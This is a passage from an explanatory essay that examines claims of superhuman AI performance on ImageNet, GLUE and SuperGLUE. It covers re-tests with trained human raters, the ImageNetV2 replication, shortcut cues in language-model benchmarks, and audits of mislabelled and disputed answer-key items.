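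Later systems removed some of the doubt about the overall result. T5 averaged 90.3 on GLUE in October 2019, more than three points above the human baseline, although people were still ahead on RTE and WNLI. Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* claimed that another of the company's systems, T-NLRv5, had reached human parity on MNLI and RTE, which it described as the last two GLUE tasks where systems trailed people. On MNLI, T-NLRv5 scored 92.5 and people scored 92.4. That difference is half an item in a sample of 500, which is too small to justify "surpassing", so "parity" is a fair description.

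Microsoft also displayed some MNLI items that T-NLRv5 got right and a Microsoft researcher got wrong. These examples show that MNLI items can be difficult, but because they were selected, they can't show how often this happened or how often the researcher was right and the system wrong.

### Two companies pass the SuperGLUE baseline

SuperGLUE's human baseline lasted longer than GLUE's. When the benchmark appeared in 2019, the best machine baseline scored 71.5, nearly 20 points below the human baseline. By October, T5 had reached 88.9, less than a point below people. T5's developers were surprised by how the scores varied across tasks. The model exceeded the human scores by a large margin on the two reading tasks, MultiRC and ReCoRD, while people had perfect scores on COPA and WSC. The developers suspected that the measures for the reading tasks might favour machine-generated answers.

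They did not test this idea, but the scoring of MultiRC makes it plausible. Each question has a list of candidate answers, nearly 11 on average in the test set, and the exact-match measure gives credit only if a rater judges all of them correctly. In one item, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party, one of whom is ill, and all five turn up. The question is whether the sick friend recovered. The answer key marks "Yes", "Yes, she recovered" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party" as correct, though the last is more of a reason than an answer. A rater who rejects it gets no exact-match credit for the question. People scored 51.9 on this measure and T5 scored 63.3.

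Systems from Microsoft and Google passed the overall human baseline of 89.8 within about a week of each other. Microsoft's was a DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. A revised version of *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that this single model scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020. Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021, and an ensemble of DeBERTa models, which combines their outputs, scored 90.3 the next day.

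News reports differ on whether Google or Microsoft was first to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, credits Google because he compares its entry with Microsoft's ensemble, which came a day later. If Microsoft's single model counts, Microsoft was first by a week, though its score beat the human baseline by the smallest margin the leaderboard can display.

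The table below shows where the points came from. For the three tasks with two measures, each figure is the average of both.

| Task | Origin of the human score | People | T5 + Meena | DeBERTa ensemble | Ensemble's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | new, 100 items | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CB | new, 100 items | 97.4 | 96.7 | 96.7 | −0.7 |
| COPA | new, 100 items | 100.0 | 97.4 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
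| MultiRC | earlier paper | 66.9 | 75.7 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | earlier paper | 91.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE | Nangia and Bowman | 93.6 | 92.7 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC | earlier paper | 80.0 | 77.9 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| WSC | new, all 146 items | 100.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Overall | | 89.8 | 90.2 | 90.3 | +0.5 |

People were still ahead of both systems on five of the eight tasks. In the overall score, the ensemble gained 1.1 points on people from MultiRC alone, more than twice its final lead. Without MultiRC, people would have led 93.1 to 92.3. T5's developers had already questioned the measure used for MultiRC, and the human score on that task came from a different test set.

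None of this makes the reported scores wrong. The ensemble exceeded the published baseline under the benchmark's rules, and its developers could not choose which tasks counted. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) accurately states that the average score across the tasks had exceeded that of a human baseline, and that this did not mean systems had surpassed people on every task.

### What the developers conceded

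Microsoft announced the result under the headline "Microsoft DeBERTa surpasses human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark" and called the ensemble's half-point lead a "decent margin". In the same announcement, Microsoft writes that the model is "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence of NLU" (natural language understanding), because people can use what they know from other tasks to solve a new one with little or no demonstration.

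This is close to what Nangia and Bowman had measured when they cut BERT's training set to 1,000 examples. The concession is substantial because the human baseline on most SuperGLUE tasks came from people who were new to the task, while the systems had been trained on its training set. But the same passage calls the result "an important milestone toward general AI", so readers could come away with either message.

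Some of the coverage made the stronger claim. The headline of HotHardware's *Microsoft AI Surpasses Humans In Natural Language Understanding With SuperGLUE Benchmark* presented a half-point lead in average score as superiority in natural language understanding as a whole. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* repeated Microsoft's caveat and explained where the human scores came from, but it mistook the 30 practice items for the test. It also noted that Google had not yet explained its entry.

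Bowman told VentureBeat that the results reflected real innovations, especially in models that learn from unlabelled text and then adapt to particular tasks. He also saw no reason to believe SuperGLUE could detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the differences between their scores are weak evidence of which is better.

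GLUE had reached that point in 2019, when Wang and colleagues judged it no longer suitable for measuring progress, and SuperGLUE followed. Codesota, a website that compiles benchmark results, lists a top SuperGLUE score of 91.3 from October 2022. That is one point higher than DeBERTa's ensemble had scored 21 months earlier. In the 20 months before DeBERTa's result, the best score had risen by almost 19 points. According to Codesota, the developers of later large language models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, do not submit them to the leaderboard. Codesota still lists the 2019 human score of 89.8.

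## Re-tests with trained people and with new test items

The published human baselines on ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE stayed the same after systems passed them. Researchers re-tested the superhuman claims by training more people for longer and comparing them with newer models, and by collecting new test items. The 2020 study by Shankar and colleagues, the largest test of people on ImageNet's full list of categories, took the first approach and also used new test items.

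### Five raters and two months of practice

Five of the study's six authors were the raters, identified as A to E. They write that it would have been hard to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 categories and label thousands of images.

They began with a new answer key, because they thought neither of the usual measures meant much. If a photograph labelled "picket fence" shows a gown in front of a picket fence, top-1 accuracy counts "gown" as an error. Top-5 error is too lenient. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a rater who can't tell them apart can name all five and be marked correct.

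A, B and C therefore spent three months, starting in November 2018, reviewing the best guesses of 72 models for 40,683 images. They marked each guess as right or wrong, so an image could have several correct labels. Multi-label accuracy is the share of images for which a single guess matches any of the image's correct labels.

A, B and C then stayed away from the images for six months. In October 2019 they began to practise together with D and E, who had never seen the test images. All five worked on 3,000 other images from the validation set, and they planned the practice around the causes of Karpathy's errors in 2014:

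- For similar categories, they made exercises with only terriers, monkeys or stingrays, for example, and immediate feedback. They wrote a 400-page labelling guide with entries for 431 categories, and a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience helped with the hardest breeds.
- For categories that a rater might forget, they built a page with a text search and a browsable map of the whole list.
- For the shortage of examples, they gave each rater 100 training photographs per category to look at during the test, compared with Karpathy's 13.

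The test ran for 28 days from December 2019. Each rater labelled 2,000 images in random order, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a new set of images collected to replicate the ImageNet test. Half of the images took 26 seconds or less, but a few took up to 40 minutes. The median rater spent 36 hours on the task.

These are the multi-label accuracies in per cent. "Objects" are the 590 categories of inanimate things; nearly all the rest are animals.

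| | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 75.7 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 92.3 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes (best model) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| Rater A | 91.9 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 96.7 |
| Rater B | 94.7 | 98.3 | 93.9 | 97.8 |
| Rater C | 96.2 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Rater D | 95.7 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 98.4 |
| Rater E | 97.3 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 97.0 |

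### How the verdict depends on the rater

On the original ImageNet images, FixRes scored higher than trained humans A and B and lower than C, D and E. If Shankar and colleagues had tested only one person, they could have reported that FixRes was 3.6 points better than a trained human (A) or 1.8 points worse (E). D's lead over FixRes was 0.2 points, or two images in a thousand.

The researchers checked E's lead with McNemar's test, which counts only the images that exactly one of the two got right, and found a p-value of 0.037. That is modest evidence, since E was the best of five raters and may have done so well partly by luck. That doubt doesn't apply to ImageNetV2, where all five raters beat every model, and even B, the fourth best, beat FixRes with a p-value of 0.0002.

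Shankar and colleagues report that their five raters were 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015. Even A, the weakest rater, therefore beat the systems that Kaiming He's team and others had compared with Karpathy. This is evidence that the superhuman claims of 2015 were false of trained people, which is a stronger objection than saying that one man's score was too little to support them. The comparison doesn't repeat the 2015 contest, though, which allowed five guesses and used the old answer key.

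### Dogs and cups

People and models made different mistakes. Every rater beat FixRes on objects, the best by 4.1 points on ImageNet and 10.7 on ImageNetV2. Rater A's low overall score came almost entirely from animals. A was right on 97% of objects but only about 85% of everything else (calculated from the table), while FixRes did about equally well on both.

All five raters misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects such as a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Without the dog categories, four of the five raters beat FixRes on the original ImageNet images as well.

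The raters also seem to have known which images were hard for them. On the roughly three quarters of images where the median rater took a minute or less, all five raters beat the best model on both test sets.

### Weak points of the test

The people who took the test also settled the answer key. The first key covered only models' guesses, so after the test the raters had to judge one another's guesses too. They could not see which labels were their own, and they mixed in guesses from models. These precautions guard against favouritism, but the raters still had the advantage of having written the labelling guide that defined the borders between categories, while the models had learned those borders from ImageNet's original labels. That advantage could matter for a lead of one or two points on animals, but it is hard to see how it could produce a lead of ten points on cups and nails.

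A, B and C had also seen the test images and their labels before. If memory had helped them much, they should have outscored D and E, but A and B had the two lowest scores. D and E both beat the best model.

The raters practiced for about two months, and A, B and C had also trained earlier. Though long for an experiment, this is a short time to learn a skill. Shankar and colleagues expect that people could do better with more training and warn against treating their figures as the limit of human accuracy.

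### How ImageNetV2 came about

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether models would do as well on new images of the same kind. Developers had been tuning their systems on the same validation images for years. To collect new images, the researchers repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, from about the same years as the originals, and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48 with the definition of a category. At least ten workers saw each photograph. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of those workers who picked it as an example of the category, which is a rough measure of how easy the object is to recognise.

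The workers' grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the researchers knew how often people selected those. They then chose ten new photographs per category in three different ways, which gave three test sets of 10,000 images:

| Version of ImageNetV2 | How the researchers chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in models' top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | same spread of frequencies as the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
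| Threshold0.7 | any images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | the ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

ImageNetV2 usually refers to the first version. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on this version. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

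drop = (old test − old source) + (old source − new source) + (new source − new test).

Here "old test" and "new test" are a model's accuracies on the two sets of images, and "old source" and "new source" are the accuracies it would have on an unlimited supply of images of each kind. The last part is chance, and with 10,000 images it is at most about one point. The first part is the effect of tuning on the same test for years. If it were large, the newest models should have suffered most, because their developers had the most earlier results to build on. In fact they suffered slightly less. The models' scores lie close to a line,

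new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the middle part was the main cause and that the new images were slightly harder, though they could not rule out that tuning had cost every model about the same amount.

The table gives another reason for caution about any human baseline on ImageNet. All three versions contain photographs that the researchers checked by hand, yet models scored about 14 points higher on the easiest version than on the hardest. A small change in how the organisers picked the images could have created or erased a lead of a fraction of a point over Karpathy.

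### Why the new images were harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a noisy measurement, so an image that 60% of all workers would select may get eight votes out of ten by luck. An image with eight votes was more likely to have been lucky if it came from the Flickr candidates, which included many poor images, than if it came from the original ImageNet, whose images had already passed one selection.

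In a simplified model of this process, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set is as good as the original images, and the rest is only as good as the unfiltered candidates. Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how much the candidates vary. With ten workers and α and β both set to 2, as in the researchers' illustration, 29% of the set would be only as good as the unfiltered candidates.

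Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new workers, who selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%. After correcting for the bias, the researchers could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

Some of the remaining drop may come from the answer key, which lists only one label per image. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models on both sets. The models' top-1 accuracy was between 6 and 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and it was less than one point for 78 of the models.

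That would make many models as steady as the human raters, but different projects relabelled the two sets. In their labels, about 48% of the ImageNetV2 images have more than one correct answer, compared with 16% of the originals. Shankar and colleagues had found a much smaller difference in their samples, 34.4% compared with 30.0%. An image is easier to classify correctly when more answers are accepted, so the gap may have disappeared partly because the new set was labelled more generously.

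None of this accounts for the difference between models and people. Shankar and colleagues used the same procedure for both halves of their test, and FixRes still lost 5.9 points while no rater lost as much as one point. The ImageNetV2 images they had relabelled came from all three versions, and they didn't report how many of the 1,000 in the test came from each, so the size of the models' drop is hard to interpret. But people and models labelled the same images, so if the new ones were harder, they were harder for models and made almost no difference to trained people.

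### Language tests without accidental cues

New test items exposed a different weakness in language models. A dataset can contain accidental cues that let a model answer correctly without understanding the sentences. A model that learns these cues can score close to a human baseline but fail on items where the cues are missing or misleading.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for such cues in MNLI, the largest of GLUE's tasks on inference between sentences. In MNLI, when all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, the first usually implies the second. The researchers built 30,000 new pairs with this overlap, and in half of them the first sentence does not imply the second. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, trained on MNLI, was about 84% accurate on MNLI's own items. On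 that half of the new pairs, it scored far below the 50% that random guessing would give.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports an even clearer case. The task, which isn't part of GLUE or SuperGLUE, is to choose which of two statements connects a claim to the reason given for it. BERT's best run was 77% accurate, three points below the average untrained person. But the word "not" was more common in the correct statements than in the wrong ones, and other words gave similar hints. Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that these words appeared equally often in correct and wrong statements. BERT's best result fell to 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

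Both studies concern models of 2019, before any system had passed SuperGLUE's human baseline, and they don't describe later ones. McCoy and his co-authors found that BERT did much better on their kind of item once they added similar examples to its training. The studies matter here because they show that a score may not reflect the ability people take it to measure. A person who gets 80% on Niven and Kao's task has presumably read the arguments, but we can't infer from BERT's 77% that it did anything comparable.

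### Models since 2020

The raters kept their overall lead on the original ImageNet images for about two years. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large Google model, made on the 20,000 ImageNet images that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. A panel of five reviewers decided that 298 of these were correct answers, unclear cases or the result of a faulty label.

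The reviewers went through the mistakes of a second model, Greedy Soups, in the same way. They then scored both models and E, the best human rater of 2020, on the 1,000 original ImageNet images that E had labelled:

| | All | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Rater E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Greedy Soups was ahead of E by 12 images in 1,000. E's remaining lead on objects is about one image, effectively a tie. The new answer key helped the models, because the reviewers looked for labelling errors where the models had apparently failed. But Greedy Soups had already scored 98.1% on the full 20,000 images before anyone reviewed its own new guesses, so that review did not create its lead.

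A superhuman claim about these 1,000 images would therefore have much better support than the claims of 2015, because it would rest on a stricter measure, a corrected answer key, and a comparison with the best of five trained people. It would still be a claim about average accuracy. Vasudevan and colleagues judged about 36% of Greedy Soups' remaining mistakes to be major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who knew the categories. For ViT-3B, 41% were major, including one in which the model classified a tray of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

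A broader study suggests that major mistakes disappear first as models improve, although the comparison of these two models showed no sign of this. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, used software to sort the errors of 962 models and found that the share of severe failures fell quickly as accuracy rose. They counted an error as severe if it fitted none of their milder explanations, such as confusion between similar breeds, so their severe failures are not quite the same as the reviewers' major mistakes.

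It is unknown whether people still lead on ImageNetV2, because none of the later studies discussed here tested both trained people and new models on it. The seven-point human lead of 2020 therefore applies only to models of that year. ViT-3B made more than 900 apparent errors on ImageNetV2, but Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a sample of 100 and found that 47 were not real errors, because either the label was faulty or the model's guess was correct. The model's score is therefore not settled. Results from Anzaku and colleagues suggest that many models now lose little accuracy on the new images, subject to the reservation about labels already mentioned.

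More recent model scores can't be compared directly with E's. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and tested current models on them. EVA-02, a specialised image model, reached 91.4%, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 77.6%. Both figures are below E's 97.3%, but they come from a different answer key with different rules about which objects count, and the paper reports no human score on that key. Concluding from these scores that people have regained the lead would repeat the earlier mistake in the other direction.

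### Are trained raters still typical people?

A defender of the superhuman claims could reply that these raters were no longer typical, because hardly anyone spends two months learning to distinguish breeds of terrier. On this view, a machine that outperforms ordinary people has outperformed humans, however well the five specialists do.

The reply is right about ordinary people. In AI Impacts' informal test, the median untrained person missed 19% of the images even with five guesses per image. Shankar and colleagues did not test untrained people, and they list as an open question whether such people's accuracy would hold as steady on new images as the trained raters' did. Volkov and colleagues write that, in their experience, a language model alone now labels images better than crowdworkers who lack substantial training.

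But the reply doesn't support the 2015 claims, because Karpathy, whom those systems beat, had also trained. AlexNet had probably outperformed an untrained person in 2012, so the results of February 2015 were not a milestone by that standard. If the standard is a trained person, testing five trained people is better than testing one.

The raters already knew what everyday objects such as cups look like, so for objects, their two months of training mainly taught them which categories were on the list. That knowledge is more a requirement of this particular test than a part of eyesight. The models had far more training. ImageNet's training set has over 400 times as many labelled images as the raters practised on, and FixRes had also learned from a billion Instagram photographs. It would be odd to call the raters over-trained while accepting the models' training.

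The objection has more force for dogs, since telling a kuvasz from a Great Pyrenees is a skill most people lack. A company that would otherwise hire untrained workers to sort photographs by breed has good reason to compare a model with those workers. The company learns which of the two to use, but not how well people can recognise dogs. Even the results from the five trained raters answer that question only in part, because the best and worst of them were still 5.4 points apart after much the same practice.

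## Audits of the answer keys

Shankar and colleagues replaced ImageNet's answer key before they tested anyone. This mattered because, if enough labels are wrong, a model can outscore people who answer more of the items correctly. The models on these benchmarks learned from labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels. If that procedure makes a systematic error, such as labeling photographs of one snake species as another, a model can learn the error in training and repeat it on the test, where it is marked right and a person who names the snake correctly is marked wrong.

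### How a flawed key can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test has 1,000 items with two possible answers each, and the key is wrong on 100 of them. A person answers 97% of the items correctly, both where the key is right and where it is wrong. A model answers 95% of the correctly labelled items correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on half of the mislabelled ones.

| | 900 well-labelled items | 100 mislabelled items | Score on the key | True accuracy |
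|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 873 right, 27 wrong | 97 right, 3 wrong | 87.6% | 97.0% |
| Model | 855 right, 45 wrong | 50 right, 50 wrong | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The person gets credit for 873 correct answers and three mistakes that match wrong labels. The model gets credit for 855 correct answers and 50 mistakes that match wrong labels. The model therefore scores 2.9 points higher than the person, although its true accuracy is 6.5 points lower.

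Let e be the share of wrong labels, h the person's accuracy and r the share of wrong labels that the model repeats. The key then shifts the comparison in the model's favour by

2e · (r − (1 − h)),

which here is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.03), or 9.4 points. The part in brackets is the difference between how often the model and the person repeat the key's errors. If the model repeated only 3% of them, as the person does by accident, both would lose equally and the person would keep a true lead of 1.8 points. The model takes the lead on the key once it repeats more than 21% of the errors.

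Wrong labels therefore favour a model only if it can predict them. It can learn an error that recurs in the training set, but it can't predict a worker's careless click. A few predictable errors could account for a narrow lead. With the example's values for h and r, wrong labels on about 0.5% of items would be enough to produce the half-point lead of Microsoft's DeBERTa ensemble on SuperGLUE.

### ImageNet's labels, checked again in 2026

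The most thorough audit of ImageNet is ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026. Seven people trained by the researchers relabelled the 50,000 validation images. They were not experts on the animals, though some were dog or car enthusiasts. They worked on related categories, such as the terriers, together. They began by looking through the photographs and writing a definition of each category, because the official names can mislead. The images labelled "tiger cat", for example, include tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

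The annotators then drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice at once. They had first tried to label every object, but the labels depended on how hard each person looked for objects a few dozen pixels wide. Software suggested boxes and categories, which the annotators could accept or ignore.

About 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 4,150 images, the annotators did not find the labelled object but did find one from another category. Another 1,886 images, or 3.8%, show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories (both counts calculated from the published totals). One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which looks almost identical. The researchers identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

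More than one label is valid for 33.3% of the images. A photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt.

The researchers scored ten models on both keys, leaving out images with no valid category. The table lists seven of the models. The last column, calculated from the published figures, covers only the 4,150 images that show a different category from their original label.

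| Model | Type | Original key | New key | Change | Correct on the 4,150 mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | language model that accepts images | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL | language model that accepts images | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 45% |
| Gemma 4 | language model that accepts images | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 | 45% |
| SigLIP2-g | trained on images with text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 40% |
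| EffNetV2 | trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 34% |
| EffNet-L2 | trained on ImageNet's labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 | 35% |
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 34% |

EVA-02 is the most accurate model overall, but it does worse than the three language models on the mislabelled images. Its total hardly changed under the new key because it gained credit for about 1,400 answers that the old key had counted as errors and lost credit for at least 1,370 where it had reproduced the wrong label. EVA-02 therefore repeated the old key's error on at least a third of the mislabelled images. In the worked example, a model that repeated a third of the errors would still have outscored the person.

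The language models are closer to the person in the example because they depend much less on ImageNet's labels. With the new key, EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 fell from 18.8 points to 13.7, so more than a quarter of its original lead came from the original labels.

Corrected errors explain only part of the language models' gain. The new key is more lenient, because it accepts several answers on a third of the images. The annotators may also have favoured the software's suggestions. Language models supplied these suggestions in a second round of checking, which was still under way when the paper appeared. An earlier trial with GPT-4o gives some idea of the risk and the benefit. Annotators looked again at difficult images on which the model's answer differed from theirs, and they adopted its answer in about half of the cases.

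### What earlier audits found

Two teams studied in 2020 what models learn from ImageNet's labels. One of them, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, used images with several valid labels in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). More than three quarters of the photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked a valid label at random would match the original label on 29.9% of the images labeled "desktop computer". Noisy Student, one of the best models of the time, matched it on 71.1%.

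Models can predict an ImageNet label even when most people think another object is the main one in the image. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose the main object in each image. In a sample of 10,000 images, they found 2,156 with several objects. On 650 of these, most people chose a different object from the one on the label, yet the models still predicted the label much more often than expected by chance. For example, in images labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, people tend to choose the military uniform, which takes up more of the picture. A model can learn that a uniform worn with such a helmet usually has the label "pickelhaube".

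Such patterns arise because the search that found a photograph also supplied its label, and workers only had to confirm it. When Tsipras and his co-authors repeated the confirmation step with other plausible labels, workers chose at least one of these as often as the original on nearly 40% of the images. They could not know that ImageNet's list of labels contained a better fit.

Beyer and his co-authors also found evidence that models can avoid repeating mistakes in their training labels. They had five raters judge labels proposed by a group of models, and built a new key from the answers. The original labels were 90.0% accurate on this key, while Noisy Student and another model, BiT-L, both reached 90.5%. Careless mistakes probably cancel out over more than a million training images, so a model can end up more accurate than the labels it was trained on. But the lead is small, and BiT-L was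 one of the models that proposed the labels. The researchers also kept the original label unchecked wherever all the proposing models agreed with it, so any error that all of them had learned stayed in the key.

Vasudevan and colleagues started their 2022 review from models' apparent mistakes, so they could not find images where a model was marked correct for giving the same wrong label as the answer key. ReImageNet covers those images too.

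### How many labels are wrong?

The audits agree that ImageNet has many wrong labels, but they often disagree about which ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares ReImageNet with the labels from Beyer and his co-authors. After Guo excluded the images that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to Beyer's labels. The two audits agreed on whether the original label was wrong for 86% of these images, so both rejected it for only about 6%.

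Guo also directed AI coding agents in experiments on the images for which none of 66 models trained on ImageNet gave the key's label. Of the 1,833 such images with a clear verdict in ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label. These mislabeled images make up about a fifth of all the wrong labels. On the other four fifths, at least one model gave the same wrong answer as the key. With so many models, one may match the key by luck, so this test may overcount predictable errors, but the result fits the view that some errors are predictable and others are not.

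All these figures are far above the 0.3% that Russakovsky and colleagues found in their sample of test images. Part of the difference probably comes from how the labels were checked. Someone who checks whether "Saharan horned viper" is a reasonable label for a picture of a horned snake will accept it, but may not if they have to choose between that and "sidewinder". ReImageNet's annotators had also rewritten many of the definitions and worked on the validation images rather than the test images.

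Wrong labels may have raised Karpathy's error rate by less than the 12% figure implies. With five guesses per image, he missed the label on only 5.1% of the test images. If 12% of those labels were wrong by ReImageNet's standard, he must have included the wrong label among his guesses on at least 6.9% of the images. That is quite possible, because he had practised on ImageNet's own labels and five guesses leave room for both snakes in the worked example. The person in that example has only one guess and no such practice. The audits therefore don't establish that a better key would have changed the 2015 result.

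### Mislabelled items in SuperGLUE

Tedeschi and colleagues looked for errors in SuperGLUE by reading through the data for five tasks on which the human score seemed suspiciously low. These three items are among the clearest:

| Task | What the passage says | Question | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. | Is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel? | yes |
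| MultiRC | The force needed to move an object also depends on its mass. | What factors change the motion of a moving object? | "Mass of the object" is correct; "The object's mass" is not |
| MultiRC | The art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at the age of 81. | How old was he when he died? | "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are correct; "81" is not |

On MultiRC, a single wrong label in the answer key is enough to deny a careful reader exact-match credit for the whole question. But a model is also unlikely to guess that the key marks "81" wrong and "At the age of 81" right, so such errors should lower human and model scores about equally.

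Another problem with MultiRC is that its answer key accepts incomplete answers. One question, about the plot of a thriller, asks which two people the characters plan to murder. The key marks "Bruno's father" and "Guy's wife" as each correct, although each names only one victim. A reader who takes the question literally will reject both. Tedeschi and his co-authors write that such cases are very frequent in MultiRC and may have lowered the human score. A model can learn from the training set that incomplete answers count as correct. This may partly explain the DeBERTa ensemble's large lead on MultiRC, but nobody has measured how much.

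The list contains 28 items across the five tasks. The researchers picked them by hand, so the items don't show how common errors are in SuperGLUE, and the paper doesn't estimate an error rate. The items also presumably come from the public training and development sets, since the organisers keep the test answers secret. They are therefore better evidence of errors in the data models learned from than of errors in the questions on which models beat people.

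Some of the 28 are debatable. In an item from CommitmentBank, a speaker says of an author's books, "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" The key treats this as contradicting the claim that someone has made a movie. The researchers would label it neutral, because the speaker doesn't know. But the key is defensible, because the task is about what a speaker is committed to, and people who say "I don't think so" usually mean no.

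### Wrong labels and disputed items

A label is wrong if competent people who know the rule and examine the item carefully would agree on a different answer. The shower gel question is a clear example. An item is disputed if such people would still disagree with each other. Correcting the key fixes a wrong label, but changing the label on a disputed item would only penalize a different group of reasonable people.

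A low human score can come from either, or from a rule that no one explained to the raters, as may have happened with the Quora questions on which unanimous panels contradicted GLUE's key. ReImageNet's annotators often found gaps in the rules, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. The researchers therefore marked toys, drawings and reflections separately. Other images stayed uncertain even with a clear rule. White cream on someone's skin could be sunscreen or body paint, and the annotators could only guess from the beach or the festival in the background.

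Tedeschi and his co-authors studied disagreement directly at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022. They gave 25 participants six items from Word in Context (WiC), SuperGLUE's test of word senses. WiC's creators took their examples from dictionaries and similar resources, which they assumed would clearly separate a word's senses. The participants saw no dictionary definitions, as in the original human test.

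| Word | First context | Second context | Answer key | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | a phone line that was dead | a dedicated line | same | 11 | 14 |
| love | a mother's love | the theatre as someone's first love | different | 9 | 16 |
| work | dough that does not work easily | to work the phones | different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | to fall asleep | to fall to pieces | same | 7 | 17 |
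| picture | a depressing picture of life in Poland | no clear picture of himself | different | 18 | 7 |
| take | to take sugar in coffee | to take a reading of tremors | different | 4 | 21 |

The majority contradicted the key on three of the six items ("line", "fall" and "picture"). Of the 149 votes, 78 (52%) matched the key, about what guessing would give. The voters work on language and can presumably tell the senses of "line" apart, but they drew the boundaries between senses in different places from the dictionary and from one another. Tedeschi and his co-authors point out, quoting a lexicography handbook, that lexicographers disagree about these boundaries too.

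The experiment is good evidence that WiC contains disputed items, but poor evidence of how many. It used only six items, and the researchers do not explain how they chose them. The three on which the majority contradicted the key also appear in their list of problem items. In the original human test on 300 randomly chosen items, people agreed with the key about 80% of the time, so these six were far from typical. The participants were attending a conference in Denmark, and the paper does not report how many were native English speakers.

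Disputed items don't always give models an advantage over humans. A model can learn from the training set how a dictionary divides word senses, yet the leading systems stayed below the human baseline on WiC. The divisions may be too irregular to learn from a few thousand examples. Tsipras and his co-authors found something similar on ImageNet, where "laptop" and "notebook" are separate categories with nearly identical photographs. Even the best models did little better than chance on the most confusing pairs of this kind.

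With enough raters, researchers can at least measure how often people disagree. Guo did this for VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo found that 19% of the official answers were disputed, meaning that fewer than half of the ten people gave them. ImageNet, GLUE and SuperGLUE count one recorded label as correct, so a narrow majority counts the same as complete agreement in their scores.

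### Would people win on a corrected key?

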